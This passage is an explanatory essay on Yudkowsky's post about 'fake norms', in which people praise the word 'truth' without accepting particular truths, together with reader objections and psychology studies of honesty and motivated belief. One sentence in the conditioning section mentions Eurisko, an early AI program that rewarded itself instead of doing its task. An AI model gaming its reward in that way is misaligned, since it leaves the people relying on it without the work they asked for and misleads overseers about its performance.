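# Yudkowsky's "Fake Norms, or 'Truth' vs. Truth"

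## What does the post claim?

"Fake Norms, or 'Truth' vs. Truth" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 22 July 2008. Yudkowsky argues that modern society has a norm of applauding the word "truth" but no norm of accepting particular truths, such as the poor odds that one's own business will succeed. He calls praise for the word a "fake norm" when people mistake it for a commitment to truth itself.

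Yudkowsky, born in 1979, is a self-taught American writer and AI researcher best known for his warnings about advanced AI. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. A few dozen people wrote for it, according to its *About* page, but Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote most of the posts. Yudkowsky moved to a sister blog, Less Wrong, in early 2009. The essay grew out of a conversation with Hanson, and Yudkowsky presents much of it as answers to Hanson's questions.

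A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people back with approval, disapproval or punishment. Most people wait their turn in a queue, and this is a norm because the others in the line glare at anyone who pushes in. Social scientists call such a penalty a sanction, and it can be anything from a shocked look to a prison sentence. A habit has no sanction behind it. Most people sleep at night, for example, but nobody much minds if a neighbour doesn't.

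Yudkowsky never defines the term, but he uses it in roughly this sense. His argument depends on the fact that the expected conduct can be a way of talking. A community may expect its members to speak well of truth, and frown on anyone who speaks ill of it, without expecting them to believe anything they would rather not. Yudkowsky calls this a norm in favor of "truth", with quotation marks. If the community had a norm in favor of truth, without the quotation marks, it would expect people to accept unwelcome facts and show some disapproval of those who refused.

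### Applause lights

The essay is a follow-up to Yudkowsky's *Applause Lights*, from September 2007, which starts from an exchange at the Singularity Summit 2007, a conference about the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. After a speaker called for democratic, multinational development of AI, Yudkowsky asked him which of two cases was more democratic, and whether he would feel safe with either. In the first, a consortium of democratic republics builds the AI amid the usual politicking, and some interest groups get far more influence than others. In the second, rebel programmers build it in a basement and instruct it to poll everyone in the world, handing out phones to those who have none, and then to do whatever the majority wants.

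Yudkowsky wanted to find out whether the speaker believed that democratic politics works well enough in practice or that voting is morally right. The speaker didn't say. He compared Yudkowsky's first case to a magazine editorial and the second to a Hollywood plot, and offered the Human Genome Project as a better model. When Yudkowsky asked how rival interest groups would resolve their conflicts under that model, the speaker said he didn't know.

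Yudkowsky's diagnosis rests on a view of what democracy is. Its substance, he thinks, is some specific mechanism for resolving conflicts over policy. The mechanism could be a referendum, an elected legislature or even an AI that responds to voters, but it has to be something, since people who all wanted the same policies would have no use for democracy. Someone who calls for a "democratic" solution with no mechanism in mind has therefore proposed very little. He has said a word at which the audience is supposed to cheer, and the word does the job of the lit "Applause" sign that tells a studio audience when to clap. Hence the name: an applause light is a word or statement that tells the audience to approve and conveys no specific proposal. Yudkowsky also recalls a dictator who held that his country was already a democracy, though it still lacked a few factors, such as the expression of the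 people's will. (This was Roberto Viola of Argentina, in a 1981 interview.)

Yudkowsky thinks most applause lights are cruder than this and that a simple reversal test will detect them. For example, the reverse of "We need to balance the risks and opportunities of AI" is "We shouldn't balance the risks and opportunities of AI," which hardly anyone would say. If the reversed sentence sounds bizarre, everybody in the room probably took the original for granted, so it told them nothing new.

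Yudkowsky notes that the test alone doesn't show that a sentence is an applause light. A speaker may use the line about balance to introduce a topic, to stress the importance of a particular proposal for balancing, to criticise a proposal he thinks is unbalanced, or to apply a familiar idea to a subject where his listeners hadn't considered it. The sentence is probably an applause light only if no specifics follow. Yudkowsky ends with a mock speech made entirely of applause lights (plan wisely, avoid panic, avoid blind enthusiasm, respect all parties) and wonders how long an audience would take to start laughing.

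The Summit exchange is a worse example than the invented sentence. The speaker was the futurist Jamais Cascio, and the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, published the text of his talk. In it, Cascio admits that there may be no answer yet to how to "democratize the singularity", the singularity being the point at which machine intelligence would transform the world. He treats finding an answer as work still to do, and he prefers opening the software and models to millions of outside collaborators who would look for flaws. So his "I don't know" at the microphone repeated what he had already conceded in his talk. Cascio complained afterwards that Yudkowsky had left out the rest of that answer, in which Cascio called the problem unsolved and important. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the recording differed from his memory, since Cascio had brought up the genome project unprompted.

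The reversal test doesn't count against Cascio either. The opposite of his demand is that a small group should build the AI without consulting everyone else, and plenty of people would defend that. Cascio said he had expected a semi-hostile reception because he was arguing against the "rebel nerd" heroism he saw in parts of the audience, so he wasn't seeking applause. Yudkowsky's narrower complaint, that Cascio had no mechanism to offer, still holds, because opening the code to reviewers helps to find errors but doesn't settle whose interests prevail when they conflict.

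### From a phrase to a norm

Yudkowsky's 2007 writing was about sentences and the people who utter them, while the 2008 essay describes a different kind of failure, in whole communities. Although nobody had spelled out what "democratic" would require, most people could explain that "truth" requires believing what the evidence supports, even when they would prefer to believe something else. They applaud the word, but no one around them expects them to do what it requires.

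The reversal test, which Yudkowsky does not repeat in the later essay, shows this. "Truth is a good thing" has no plausible opposite, so it looks like an applause light. But the advice to believe that your company will probably fail, if the evidence points that way, has an opposite that people give as advice every day, which is that founders should be optimistic whatever the odds.

Yudkowsky begins by observing that people know they are supposed to applaud "truth", yet when the subject is a particular truth, such as whether God exists or how likely their startup is to thrive, they will say "I just want to believe" or that success requires optimism. The believer offers no reason beyond the wish, while the founder claims that the hopeful belief is useful. Neither is necessarily lying to anyone, but both have set aside a standard for what to believe. The essay is therefore mainly about self-deception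 (holding a belief because one wants it, against the evidence one has) and only secondarily about telling lies.

Hanson asked how people keep themselves from noticing the conflict, which is a natural question if one assumes that they hold a norm of accepting the truth and are breaking it. On the usual view of hypocrisy as self-deception, someone who breaks his own norm should feel some discomfort, and if he feels none, something in his mind must be hiding the breach from him.

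Yudkowsky replied that people don't have to actively prevent themselves from noticing the contradiction. He stresses that there is no norm in favor of truth for them to break, only a norm in favor of "truth". A person who praises the word and then believes what he likes about God has fully complied with that norm, so he has nothing to hide from himself. Similarly, a man who takes off his hat in church and puts it back on in the street has no contradiction to avoid noticing, because the rule he follows covers only churches.

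Yudkowsky's answer has the advantage of simplicity, since it doesn't require a hidden mechanism of suppression. But he has to explain how people could learn the norm for the word "truth" and miss the norm for conduct, when they do learn what ordinary words like "tree" refer to. He also has to account for cases where refusing the evidence does get a person into trouble, as it can with global warming. He addresses both problems in the middle of the essay.

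LessWrong readers later worked through Yudkowsky's old posts in order, and the page that opened their discussion of this one, *[SEQ RERUN] Fake Norms, or "Truth" vs. Truth*, includes a one-sentence summary from the site's wiki. According to the summary, people are supposed to cheer for the word "truth" but are much cooler towards particular truths, and this is bad. Yudkowsky's own claim is bolder, since he denies that a norm in favor of truth exists at all. But he never claims that a gap between praised words and actual conduct is bad in itself, and his closing advice depends on such a gap sometimes being harmless or even wise.

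### Diversity, free speech, democracy, love, honesty

After making his case about truth, Yudkowsky extends it to five more words, giving each about a sentence. Truth is the only word for which he explains how the two norms diverge. For the others, he relies on the reader to recognise the pattern, and the examples vary considerably in quality.

Yudkowsky writes that there is a social norm in favor of "diversity", but not diversity, and gives no argument or example to support this. He may have been thinking of an organisation that celebrates the word but hires people who all think alike.

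Yudkowsky gives only one counterexample for free speech, pornography. Presumably he thinks people with a real norm of free speech would extend it to speech they find distasteful. But that norm requires only that people tolerate such speech, not that they approve of it, and American courts have long protected most pornography as speech. For the example to work, he would need people who praise free speech and would also ban pornography. There are certainly some, but he doesn't say how common they are.

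The democracy example is more interesting because the evidence is something people fail to think of. Yudkowsky notes that most people don't spontaneously think of suggesting a vote on their arguments. This fits his reply to Hanson, since nobody has to suppress an idea that never comes up. The strength of this evidence depends on what the argument is about. Friends can sensibly vote on where to eat, and often do, but they would be foolish to vote on whether a bridge is safe. Their failure to suggest a vote about the bridge is weak evidence about their attachment to democracy.

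Yudkowsky says that people favor "love" but do not favor letting "some damn idiot" marry their daughter, even if the couple are besotted with each other. Any parent will see the point, but he is appealing to what everybody knows, and a parent who objects to the match might well claim to be acting out of love for the daughter.

The claim about honesty is the most careful of the five, because Yudkowsky grants that a norm for the conduct exists in some areas. People expect honesty about, for example, who cut down the cherry tree (an allusion to the legend in which the young George Washington confesses to his father), but not about what someone really thinks of another person's appearance. So a community's norm for a word can apply to everything the word covers, while its norm for the conduct applies to only part of that. This claim is milder and easier to believe than the one about truth. It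 also raises the possibility that truth is like honesty, with real norms in some areas of life and none in others.

### Choosing knowingly

Yudkowsky advises readers to be aware of any difference between what people praise and what they do, to judge deliberately and to "choose knowingly". He tells them not to ignore the words, since what people praise is sometimes what matters and their deeds fall short of it, or the deeds, since conduct sometimes embodies wisdom too.

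Yudkowsky's own examples show why neither the word nor the behaviour is automatically right. With truth, he evidently thinks the word is right and the behaviour wrong. With voting on arguments, the behaviour looks wiser than a literal reading of the word, at least when the argument is about a fact. Finding a fake norm is therefore only a first step, because it doesn't tell anyone whether to drop the word or change the behaviour.

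He then applies the argument to his own advice. "Sounds good, doesn't it?" he asks, and points out that everyone knows being "aware" and "choosing knowingly" must be good things. They already look suspect by the 2007 test, since nobody recommends choosing in ignorance. He asks whether this is a real norm or a fake one. He also asks whether readers can think of any stories they were told that illustrate the point, and adds that this question is not rhetorical. With it, he adds the specific content his advice needs to be more than an applause light. He asks for stories because he thinks people acquire real norms partly from them.

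Yudkowsky gives no answer, but one commenter under the post supplied part of one by listing cases where large parts of society frown on choosing knowingly. Many believers hold that faith should come by revelation, not by weighing alternatives. Patriots disapprove of a person who honestly tries to work out which country is best, or which side of a war is right. Many people think love is more virtuous when it is blind, and would be put off by a suitor who had reasoned his way to it from the other person's merits. The commenter saw loyalty as the common thread. If that is right, people in these areas not only lack a norm of choosing knowingly but will disapprove of someone who does it.

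Yudkowsky's last line is about "rationality", the word his own readers value most. He writes that a norm in favor of "rationality" is often not hard to find, but that norms favoring rationality are rarer. This is noticeably weaker than his flat denial to Hanson about truth, since it allows that some groups may have the real norm.

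## How could people learn to praise truth without learning to accept it?

Yudkowsky starts with how someone would acquire a norm in favor of truth. He says children learn norms by noticing what people do and how others react. After seeing enough cases, a child works out what they have in common, even if nobody states the rule and she never puts it into words herself.

If adults tell a child many stories about particular people who accepted hard facts, such as a scientist who admits that her theory was wrong, Yudkowsky thinks the child's brain will compress the stories into a concept of what one is supposed to do, which he describes as "the wordless act of accepting reality". The child would also learn a norm against self-deception if someone said that he didn't care about the evidence and just wanted to believe in God, and everybody else gasped. Yudkowsky thinks scientists would gasp at a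 colleague who said the same about a favourite theory.

A child may hear many people say that truth is wonderful, or that they are in favor of it, without seeing anybody accept a fact they would rather reject. The remarks have only the word "truth" and the approval in common, so she learns to approve when she hears the word.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from disapproval. Yudkowsky concedes that a person who said "I've seen the evidence on global warming but I don't want to believe it" would get into trouble, but he thinks the anger could come from a norm that global warming is bad. A child who saw only this case couldn't tell which rule the speaker had broken. To learn that the rule was against wishful thinking, she would have to see people react the same way on other subjects, including when the conclusion was one they wanted to believe themselves.

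Imagine two children, Anna and Ben. Anna's grandmother tells her about a doctor who gave up a treatment he had invented because his patients did no better with it. When Anna's uncle says at dinner that he doesn't care what his X-ray shows and just wants to believe his lungs are fine, the family goes silent. Ben's school has "Truth" carved over the door, and his parents often tell him that nothing matters more. When Ben's uncle says the same thing about his X-ray, everyone tells him to stay positive.

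At thirty, Anna and Ben have each saved for years to open a café, and an accountant friend shows them that it will almost certainly lose money. Both would agree that truth matters. Anna feels she is supposed to take the figures seriously and would be embarrassed to tell her friends that she just wants to believe in the café. She checks the figures and, if they are right, changes her plan. Ben thanks the accountant for his honesty, says that you have to believe in yourself, and signs the lease.

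Norms aren't the only influence on whether they sign. Ben might back out because he is afraid of losing his savings, and Anna might sign because she can't bear to give the café up. The account's more distinctive prediction is that if they both signed, Anna would be uneasy about ignoring the figures and Ben wouldn't be.

### Why isn't "truth" like "tree"?

Hanson objected that children see trees, hear the word "tree", and somehow learn that the word refers to the thing. He asked why they don't learn something similar about "truth", which is supposed to be good. If they did, their approval of the word ought to carry over to truth itself.

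Yudkowsky tentatively answered that a child can tell apart different uses of the same syllables. She learns that "right" means different things in "right turn" and "right answer", and she doesn't assume that the right answer is always on the right side of the page. Maybe "truth" has separate senses too. Or maybe, he added, the case is only analogous, and the brain stores norms about which words to praise and norms about which deeds to praise "as separately as left hands and leftovers".

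The comparison with "right" needs a second sense of "truth", and Yudkowsky doesn't say what it is. One commenter on the post suggested that people who praise truth with a small t often mean sincerity, or doing things in a heartfelt way, while Truth with a capital T tends to mean some ultimate reality reached through philosophy or religion. Neither has much to do with fitting beliefs to evidence, and the commenter remarked that "fact" never gets applause. This would explain the believer well, since he could praise Truth and ignore the evidence about God without inconsistency. But then he has a real norm of conduct, such as being sincere or keeping faith, that differs from the one Yudkowsky was looking for. The suggestion also doesn't explain Ben, who knows exactly what his accountant means by "true".

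The idea that the brain stores the norm of praising truth separately from the norm of accepting it mostly restates the observation that people do the first without the second. It doesn't explain why the brain would keep the two norms apart.

Yudkowsky's account of learning contains a better reply to Hanson, although he doesn't spell it out. Learning what a word refers to is different from learning a norm. Ben knows what "truth" refers to as well as he knows what "tree" refers to, but he has never seen anyone disapprove of a person for turning away from a truth. To get the norm from the word alone, he would have to reason that truth is good, that the accountant's forecast is true, and that he should therefore accept it. People don't usually learn norms by deduction. Many children know what "vegetable" refers to and have heard that vegetables are good, but still don't eat them.

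On this reading, people learn to praise truth without learning to accept it because of what they see and hear as children, and how the brain stores it doesn't matter much. This reading also makes the account testable, because changing what children see should change what they do.

### Hypocrisy and conditioning

Hanson (2003) had already discussed this gap in *The End of Hypocrisy?*, a message to a futurist mailing list. He argued that people evolved to espouse high ideals but follow them mainly under social pressure, and that they deceive themselves enough that they usually don't see the conflict. He thought that preaching, or pointing out to people how far they fall short, had mostly run its course, and he saw little sign that the experts on self-deception behaved any better than others. He thought more transparency might help, although social pressure could make hypocrisy worse on some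 issues.

Hanson's question to Yudkowsky presumably came from this view, in which Ben does hold truth as an ideal but hides from himself that he is betraying it.

Hiding the gap between what people praise and what they do sounds like hard work, since a mind would need one coherent set of opinions for making decisions and another for show. Hanson addressed this problem in a later Overcoming Bias post, *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*. Minds already think about distant or hypothetical matters in a sparse, abstract way ("far") and about immediate ones in detail ("near"). A person's image tends to matter more in far thinking, and good decisions matter more in near thinking. So a mind can, with little effort, let its far thoughts drift towards whatever looks good while its near thoughts track what works. For example, people say they want to lose weight but don't eat less. Hanson adds that we aren't very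 aware of this hypocrisy, because awareness would undermine its purpose.

Unlike separate storage, this explains why people's conduct might differ from what they praise. It fits the believer, because little in his daily life depends on whether God exists and a good deal may depend on what his congregation thinks of him. The founder is harder to explain, because his beliefs about his own company are about as near as beliefs get and his savings depend on them, so he ought to see the odds clearly. Hanson could say that the founder's optimism is for show, to impress investors and staff, but then near thinking isn't protecting his decision from that optimism.

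People are probably not so unaware, either. One reader commented under the post that dieters know their desires conflict and talk about it constantly. In *Abstractly Ideal, Concretely Selfish*, Hanson (2014) reported three psychological studies that he took to confirm his view. When participants rated the importance of various goals, they seemed to care equally about themselves and others, but when they described their lives in their own words, they seemed mainly selfish. In the third study, though, participants said that the motives in their own descriptions were more realistic and those in the ratings more idealistic. People who can say that when asked can't be hiding the difference very deeply. Another reader of Hanson's theory, on LessWrong, suggested that the gap may have no purpose, and that minds leave most beliefs unconnected because connecting every belief to every other takes too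 much time. Yudkowsky told Hanson something similar.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post thought conditioning could explain self-deception without an evolutionary story. Most people may start with a crude idea of morality as not being allowed to do what they want, and of truth as not being allowed to think what they want. Truth then feels like a rule imposed from outside, and people rebel against it when they have enough secrecy, status or social support. The commenter compared this to Eurisko, an early AI program that found a way to reward itself instead of doing its task, and suspected that many learning systems, including humans, have the same problem.

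Like Yudkowsky, this commenter starts from what children experience, but the two accounts differ in what the child learns. The commenter's child learns that she must accept the truth and resents having to, so we would expect her to behave better in company than alone. Ben never learned that he must accept the truth, and he is as cheerful about his café in front of his friends as by himself.

### Experiments with children

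Psychologists have tested part of this, with honesty in place of truth. In most of their experiments, a child peeks at a toy and then decides whether to admit it. She knows that she peeked, so the experiments measure whether she tells someone else the truth, while Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about whether people accept it themselves. The results can show whether stories and adult behaviour affect honest conduct, but not whether a child who confesses more readily is any better at facing bad news about her own plans.

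Researchers have tested the cherry-tree story that Yudkowsky alludes to. In *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?*, Lee, Talwar and colleagues (2014) studied 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. Each child sat facing away from a table and guessed which toys were on it from their sounds. The experimenter then put out a toy whose sound gave no clue, told the child not to look, and left the room for a minute while a hidden camera recorded the child. 198 of the children peeked.

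When the experimenter came back, she covered the toy and read the child either "Pinocchio", "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", "George Washington and the Cherry Tree" or, for comparison, "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with lying. She asked whether it was OK to tell lies, got the child to agree to tell the truth, and asked whether they had peeked.

Lee and colleagues had expected all three stories about honesty to work, but only the Washington story did. The odds that a peeker would confess were about three times as high after that story as after "The Tortoise and the Hare" (odds ratio 3.13, 95% confidence interval 1.42 to 6.92). The effect was modest, with the researchers putting the drop in lying at about 18%. Even in the Washington group, only about half of the peekers told the truth, against roughly 30% in the comparison group, according to Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025),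 in *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*.

Around seven in ten of the children in the comparison group who peeked agreed to tell the truth and then lied a moment later. This looks like the gap Yudkowsky describes, but the children may have had a norm of honesty and broken it because they were frightened.

Lee and colleagues suspected that the Washington story worked because George's father praises him for owning up. They read 60 more children a version in which George denies cutting down the tree, and his father finds out, takes away his axe and says he is disappointed. This version made no significant difference. Yudkowsky thinks children can learn a norm from either admirable examples or other people's disapproval, so it is awkward for his view that only the admirable example worked. But reading about a punishment is not much like watching a room go silent in disapproval.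 The children had also already peeked before they heard the story, and Sai and colleagues suggest that stories of this kind may leave them worried about getting into trouble.

Another problem with using the Washington result as support is that Yudkowsky's child generalises from stories by herself, whereas the experimenter told the children in this group that she wanted them to be like George. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they measured only the immediate effect. Sai and colleagues describe later work by another team, which found that such stories helped only when an adult encouraged the children to be like the hero.

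Sai and colleagues gave no such encouragement in their own experiment and still found an effect. They compared 108 Chinese children aged five and six, all of whom had peeked. After a story in which a boy admits to picking flowers and his uncle praises him, 13 of 36 children confessed, compared with 3 of 36 after a story about a man who gets up early to practise swordsmanship. After a story about a boy whose father punishes him for lying, 5 of 36 confessed. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain (the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.6 to 24).

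In a second study, the experimenter told the children she would be happy if they told the truth. Only 5 of 35 peekers confessed when she said this without telling a story, compared with 13 of 35 when they had heard the flower story first. This is weak evidence against Hanson's view that people follow ideals mainly under social pressure, though an adult saying she will be happy is also gentle pressure.

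Other attempts have failed with some or all of the children. Sai and colleagues report that neither kind of story increased confessions among children aged three to six in Romania. In Singapore, Ding and colleagues found that a story with a happy outcome helped three- and four-year-olds but not five- and six-year-olds. Sai and colleagues think the older children in Singapore showed no effect because the comparison group already confessed at a high rate. They also wonder whether stories work only when the characters are human, since some of the unsuccessful ones were about animals. That would fit Yudkowsky's specification of stories about "specific people", but Sai and colleagues came up with the idea after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it properly.

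The most striking figures come from older children. In a study reported in *The Influence of Different Types of Moral Stories on Honest Behaviour*, Liang, Wang and Zhou (2025) told the Washington story to Chinese children aged seven to eleven and classed 79.2% of them as honest, compared with 42.6% in the comparison group. But they counted children who never peeked as honest. The children heard the story after the chance to peek, so it can't have affected who did, and some of the difference may reflect which children happened to be in each group. They found no effect at age eleven, but they compared only 17 children, nearly all of whom were honest anyway.

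None of these experiments included a group that heard only praise for truth, which is what Yudkowsky blames for fake norms. The closest is Hays and Carver's *Follow the liar* (2014), in which adults asked children for honesty after being dishonest themselves. The study included 186 children aged three to seven. The experimenter told about half of them that there was a huge bowl of candy in the next room, then admitted that this was a trick to get them to come and play. All the children then played the toy-guessing game, and the experimenter asked all of them to tell the truth.

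According to UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie*, about 60% of the five- to seven-year-olds who had heard no lie peeked, and about 60% of those peekers lied about it. Among those who had fallen for the candy trick, the figures were nearly 80% and nearly 90%. The trick made no difference to the younger children. Both groups of older children heard the same request for honesty, so they must have been responding to what the adult had done. Yudkowsky would expect this, but Hays and Carver point out that the children may have felt no obligation to be truthful with a liar. In that case, they already had a norm of honesty, with an exception for people who break it.

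Many children hear honesty praised by adults who lie to them. Gail Heyman, a psychologist at UC San Diego, and her colleagues Diem Luu and Kang Lee surveyed 254 students and parents for a 2009 paper. Good Morning America reported that 79% of the students said they had learned as children that lying is unacceptable, and 74% of the parents said they taught this. Yet 78% of the parents said they had told their own children something like at least one of the researchers' examples of parental lies. Parents who strongly promoted honesty seemed no less likely to lie than the others, and one taught honesty by explaining that lying is for bad people and witches.

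Low, Kyeong and Setoh (2024) suggest that parents like these may be sending conflicting messages about the value of honesty and the practice of it, a distinction very close to Yudkowsky's. There is some evidence that children follow the practice. In *Parenting by Lying*, Setoh, Low and colleagues (2023) review surveys in which adults who remember their parents lying to them more also report lying more to their parents. They also describe a Canadian study of children aged six to twelve, in which those whose parents lied to them more were more likely to lie in the laboratory. But Setoh and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Parents with poor self-control may both lie more and have children who lie more, regardless of what the children learn from watching them.

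## Do people really lack a norm for truth?

People can praise truth without accepting any particular truth, so the evidence has to come from how they treat someone who refuses to accept one. In *Epistemic Normativity and Social Norms*, the philosopher Graham (2014) uses a definition from Philip Pettit that requires more than approval and disapproval, and Pettit adds that "lip service is not enough". People must also generally conform to the norm, and the approval and disapproval must help explain why they do.

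Regular exercise doesn't meet this definition, since people recommend it but don't do it. Graham calls this a social standard. Yudkowsky doesn't consider that accepting the truth might be one too. People might sincerely recommend it, and think less of themselves when they don't do it, yet seldom manage it.

### The global warming test

Yudkowsky considers one case in which people disapprove of ignoring evidence. They get angry at someone who refuses the evidence on global warming, but he thinks this anger may only enforce a view about global warming.

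That reply could explain away any example, but it also suggests a test, which is whether people condemn self-deception that favours their own side. Suppose some climate campaigners are discussing a recent flood, and one of them says she has seen good evidence that warming had nothing to do with it but doesn't want to believe it. She is doing what the climate sceptic did, except that her wishful thinking helps the campaigners' cause. If they are as shocked by her as they would be by him, they have a norm against self-deception. If they accept her attitude, their anger at the sceptic was about global warming.

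### Objections from readers

The best objection in the 2008 comments was that people do have a norm for truth but let other norms outweigh it. The commenter compared it to the norm against lying, which children learn early and adults break all the time to spare someone's feelings, often without feeling that they are breaking a rule. Most people, he thought, rank truth alongside being upbeat and letting others believe what they like. Yudkowsky and many of his readers are absolutists about truth, so they may conclude that someone with a weaker commitment to it has none.

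If Yudkowsky is right, people won't mind when someone ignores the evidence, even if no other norm is involved. The commenter's view implies that people will mind when no other norm is involved, and will mind less as a competing norm gets stronger.

Another commenter thought the norm depends on the setting, since we jail people for perjury but don't punish a guest who lies about liking dinner. On this view, sanctions should be strong wherever others rely on what a person says. Yudkowsky accepts something similar for honesty, and he expects scientists to be shocked by wishful thinking. But the perjury example only shows a norm against lying, since a witness who has talked himself into a false memory isn't committing perjury.

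Yudkowsky remarked that people don't expect honesty about someone else's appearance, but a third reader denied that the polite answer is dishonest. If everyone in a culture knows that people who think one thing will say another, the words mean what people use them to mean. On this view, compliments about a new haircut shouldn't mislead anyone, and they aren't evidence of whether people value honesty. The same might apply to "you've got to be optimistic to succeed", if people hear it as encouragement rather than a forecast.

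The commenter who wrote about religion, patriotism and love made a stronger prediction than Yudkowsky's. If people in these areas value loyalty over informed choice, they will tolerate someone who ignores the evidence and think worse of someone who follows it.

In a 2012 LessWrong discussion of the post, one reader argued that most people know perfectly well that true beliefs and useful beliefs differ, and always choose the useful ones. He added that for social creatures, useful beliefs are generally the ones other people will approve of. If he is right, we would expect people to admit, when asked, that some of their beliefs lack evidence, and to hold more such beliefs when doing so benefits them personally.

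### Should founders be optimistic?

Psychologists have studied a case very close to Yudkowsky's startup example. Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) had participants read about people who might or might not succeed, for example in an essay contest or a business venture. Participants then said how each person should judge their chances, on a nine-point scale from "extremely pessimistic" to "extremely optimistic", with "accurate" in the middle. They tended to recommend optimism over accuracy.

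This may be weaker evidence for Yudkowsky than it looks. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, point out that participants may have taken "optimistic" to mean staying positive, which doesn't require a false belief. They also describe later work by Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), whose participants thought that someone still deciding whether to open a small business should be realistic about its chances, but that she should be overconfident once she had opened it.

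These participants would probably disapprove of Ben, who signed the lease on his café after seeing the accountant's figures. They seem to hold a norm for truth that applies while a person is deciding and lapses once she has decided. Yudkowsky's example is about people who already have a startup, when we would expect the norm to be weakest. But participants may also have assumed that someone who went ahead had better evidence to begin with.

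People may also recommend optimism because they overestimate how much it helps. Tenney and her colleagues falsely told some players of short games that they had done well, and told others that they had done badly. The optimists never did better than the pessimists at guessing ages, solving maths problems or finding Waldo in a picture. Other participants, who were paid for accurate predictions, expected the optimists to do better every time. Someone with this mistaken view could care about truth and still tell a founder to be overconfident, because she thinks he would lose his business if he knew the truth.

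### Loyalty against evidence

In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested what people recommend when morality and the evidence point in different directions. They gave each of 839 American adults one of six stories. In one, a newlywed learns that 70% of marriages like his end in divorce. In another, police find cocaine in the dorm room of a man's childhood friend, who swears it isn't his.

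Participants first estimated what a perfectly impartial AI would conclude from all of the character's information. They also gave the most optimistic and most pessimistic estimates the evidence allowed, and then said what the character ought to believe.

On average, participants thought the evidence supported a 31% chance of the better outcome, but that the character should put it at 41%. Just over half (53%) recommended more optimism than they thought most accurate, and 17% recommended a belief outside the range they had just said the evidence allowed. The gap was largest for the newlywed, who participants thought had a 49% chance of staying married but should believe in a 68% chance. It was only five points for the man whose friend was accused, but his optimism couldn't change what had already happened, so participants seem to have thought he owed his friend some trust.

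This fits the view that people weigh truth against other norms. Participants recommended more optimism when they felt more strongly about the moral rule in their story, and nearly half recommended no extra optimism. In a story about a woman whose husband has a rare cancer, they thought she should believe he had a 36% chance of survival when the evidence supported 24%. People who didn't care about truth could have told her to be certain he would live. But the slider for this question started at each participant's own accurate estimate, which may have kept the answers close to it.

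Participants showed less restraint when they judged a belief that someone already held. Cusimano and Lombrozo report that, in a later experiment, participants agreed that the groom's evidence favoured divorce but thought he was more justified in believing he had no chance of divorce than in believing he had a 70% chance. This is what we would expect from the comment about loyalty.

They were also more likely to say that the groom had enough evidence when he was sure his marriage would last. They still expected him to have evidence, but they required less of it for the belief they liked. This is close to a fake norm in Yudkowsky's sense, because people can insist that beliefs need sufficient evidence and then count less evidence as sufficient when a belief appeals to them.

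### Do people apply this to themselves?

Cusimano told the psychology news site PsyPost that these experiments show what people think is right, not how they reason. In PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, he adds that people might recommend such beliefs to others but think they themselves should stick to the evidence.

In *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023) then asked 347 Americans about their own beliefs on topics such as God, free will and climate change. For each topic, participants said what they believed, what their evidence supported, and whether holding the belief would make them better people or make their lives easier.

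Participants believed 90% of the claims they thought their evidence favoured, and 17% of those they thought it didn't. But the second figure was 43% among the fifth of claims they considered most morally valuable to believe. They generally felt justified in believing these claims without favourable evidence, and "God exists" was a common example.

These results support Yudkowsky against Hanson, who asked how people avoid noticing the conflict. Many of these participants had noticed that they lacked evidence and weren't troubled by it. The LessWrong reader from 2012 was half right. People do knowingly hold beliefs without evidence, but personal benefits, such as being liked or having an easier life, didn't help predict what they believed once the researchers had accounted for moral value. That may be partly because people are reluctant to admit that they believe something in order to be liked.

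Cusimano and Lombrozo also came close to running the global warming test. They gave each participant one of two real studies of tipping in Houston restaurants. The studies used nearly identical methods, but one found that ethnic minorities tipped less than white customers, and the other found no difference. The researchers expected people to judge the study with the unwelcome finding more harshly, but only if they knew what it had found.

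In this and two further experiments, participants recognised that moral concerns had influenced their judgment and still considered their reasoning ideal. This counts against people having a general norm of accepting the truth, because those with such a norm would have been unhappy to find that they had favoured the conclusion they preferred. Some participants might reply that potentially harmful claims should need stronger evidence, and some philosophers would agree. That defence doesn't help someone who believes in God while admitting that his evidence doesn't support that belief.

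### People who do have the norm

Some people do object to irrational beliefs on principle. *Moralized Rationality* (Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka, 2016) measured this attitude separately from how much people value being rational themselves. Across eight studies, mostly of American adults recruited online, participants tended to agree with statements such as "It is important to me personally to be a rational person", averaging about 5.7 on a seven-point scale. They averaged only about 3.7 on statements such as "It is immoral to hold irrational beliefs".

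In a study of 184 participants, people who placed more value on being rational scored somewhat higher on a measure of self-deception (a correlation of 0.24), which includes statements like "I never regret my decisions." People who saw rationality as a moral matter did not score higher on this measure.

Ståhl and colleagues then tested whether people sanction irrationality. In one experiment, participants read about a man called John who relied on astrology, used homeopathy or believed in creationism, or about a John who made the scientific choice. High scorers on moralising rationality blamed the irrational John much more than the rational one (3.97 against 2.23 out of 7). But low scorers also blamed him more (3.41 against 2.60), and both groups wanted to keep more distance from him. So even people who don't treat rationality as a moral matter impose mild sanctions on irrational behaviour.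 Still, some of them may have just disliked astrology or creationism, as Yudkowsky thinks people dislike global warming.

A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. A doctor advises a devout Christian patient to pray, either because he expects a placebo effect or because he believes God answers prayers. The advice is the same, so any difference in people's reactions must come from his reasons. High scorers wanted to punish the doctor who believed in prayer more than the one who expected a placebo effect (3.96 against 2.22 out of 7), even when the researchers controlled for participants' own religiosity. Low scorers showed no reliable difference.

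Yudkowsky's claim that no norm in favor of truth exists is therefore too strong. His closing remark, that norms favoring rationality are rarer than norms favoring "rationality", fits these results much better. But neither experiment asked participants to judge wishful thinking that helped their own side, so even the high scorers weren't tested on a case like the global warming example.

### Disagreement and information

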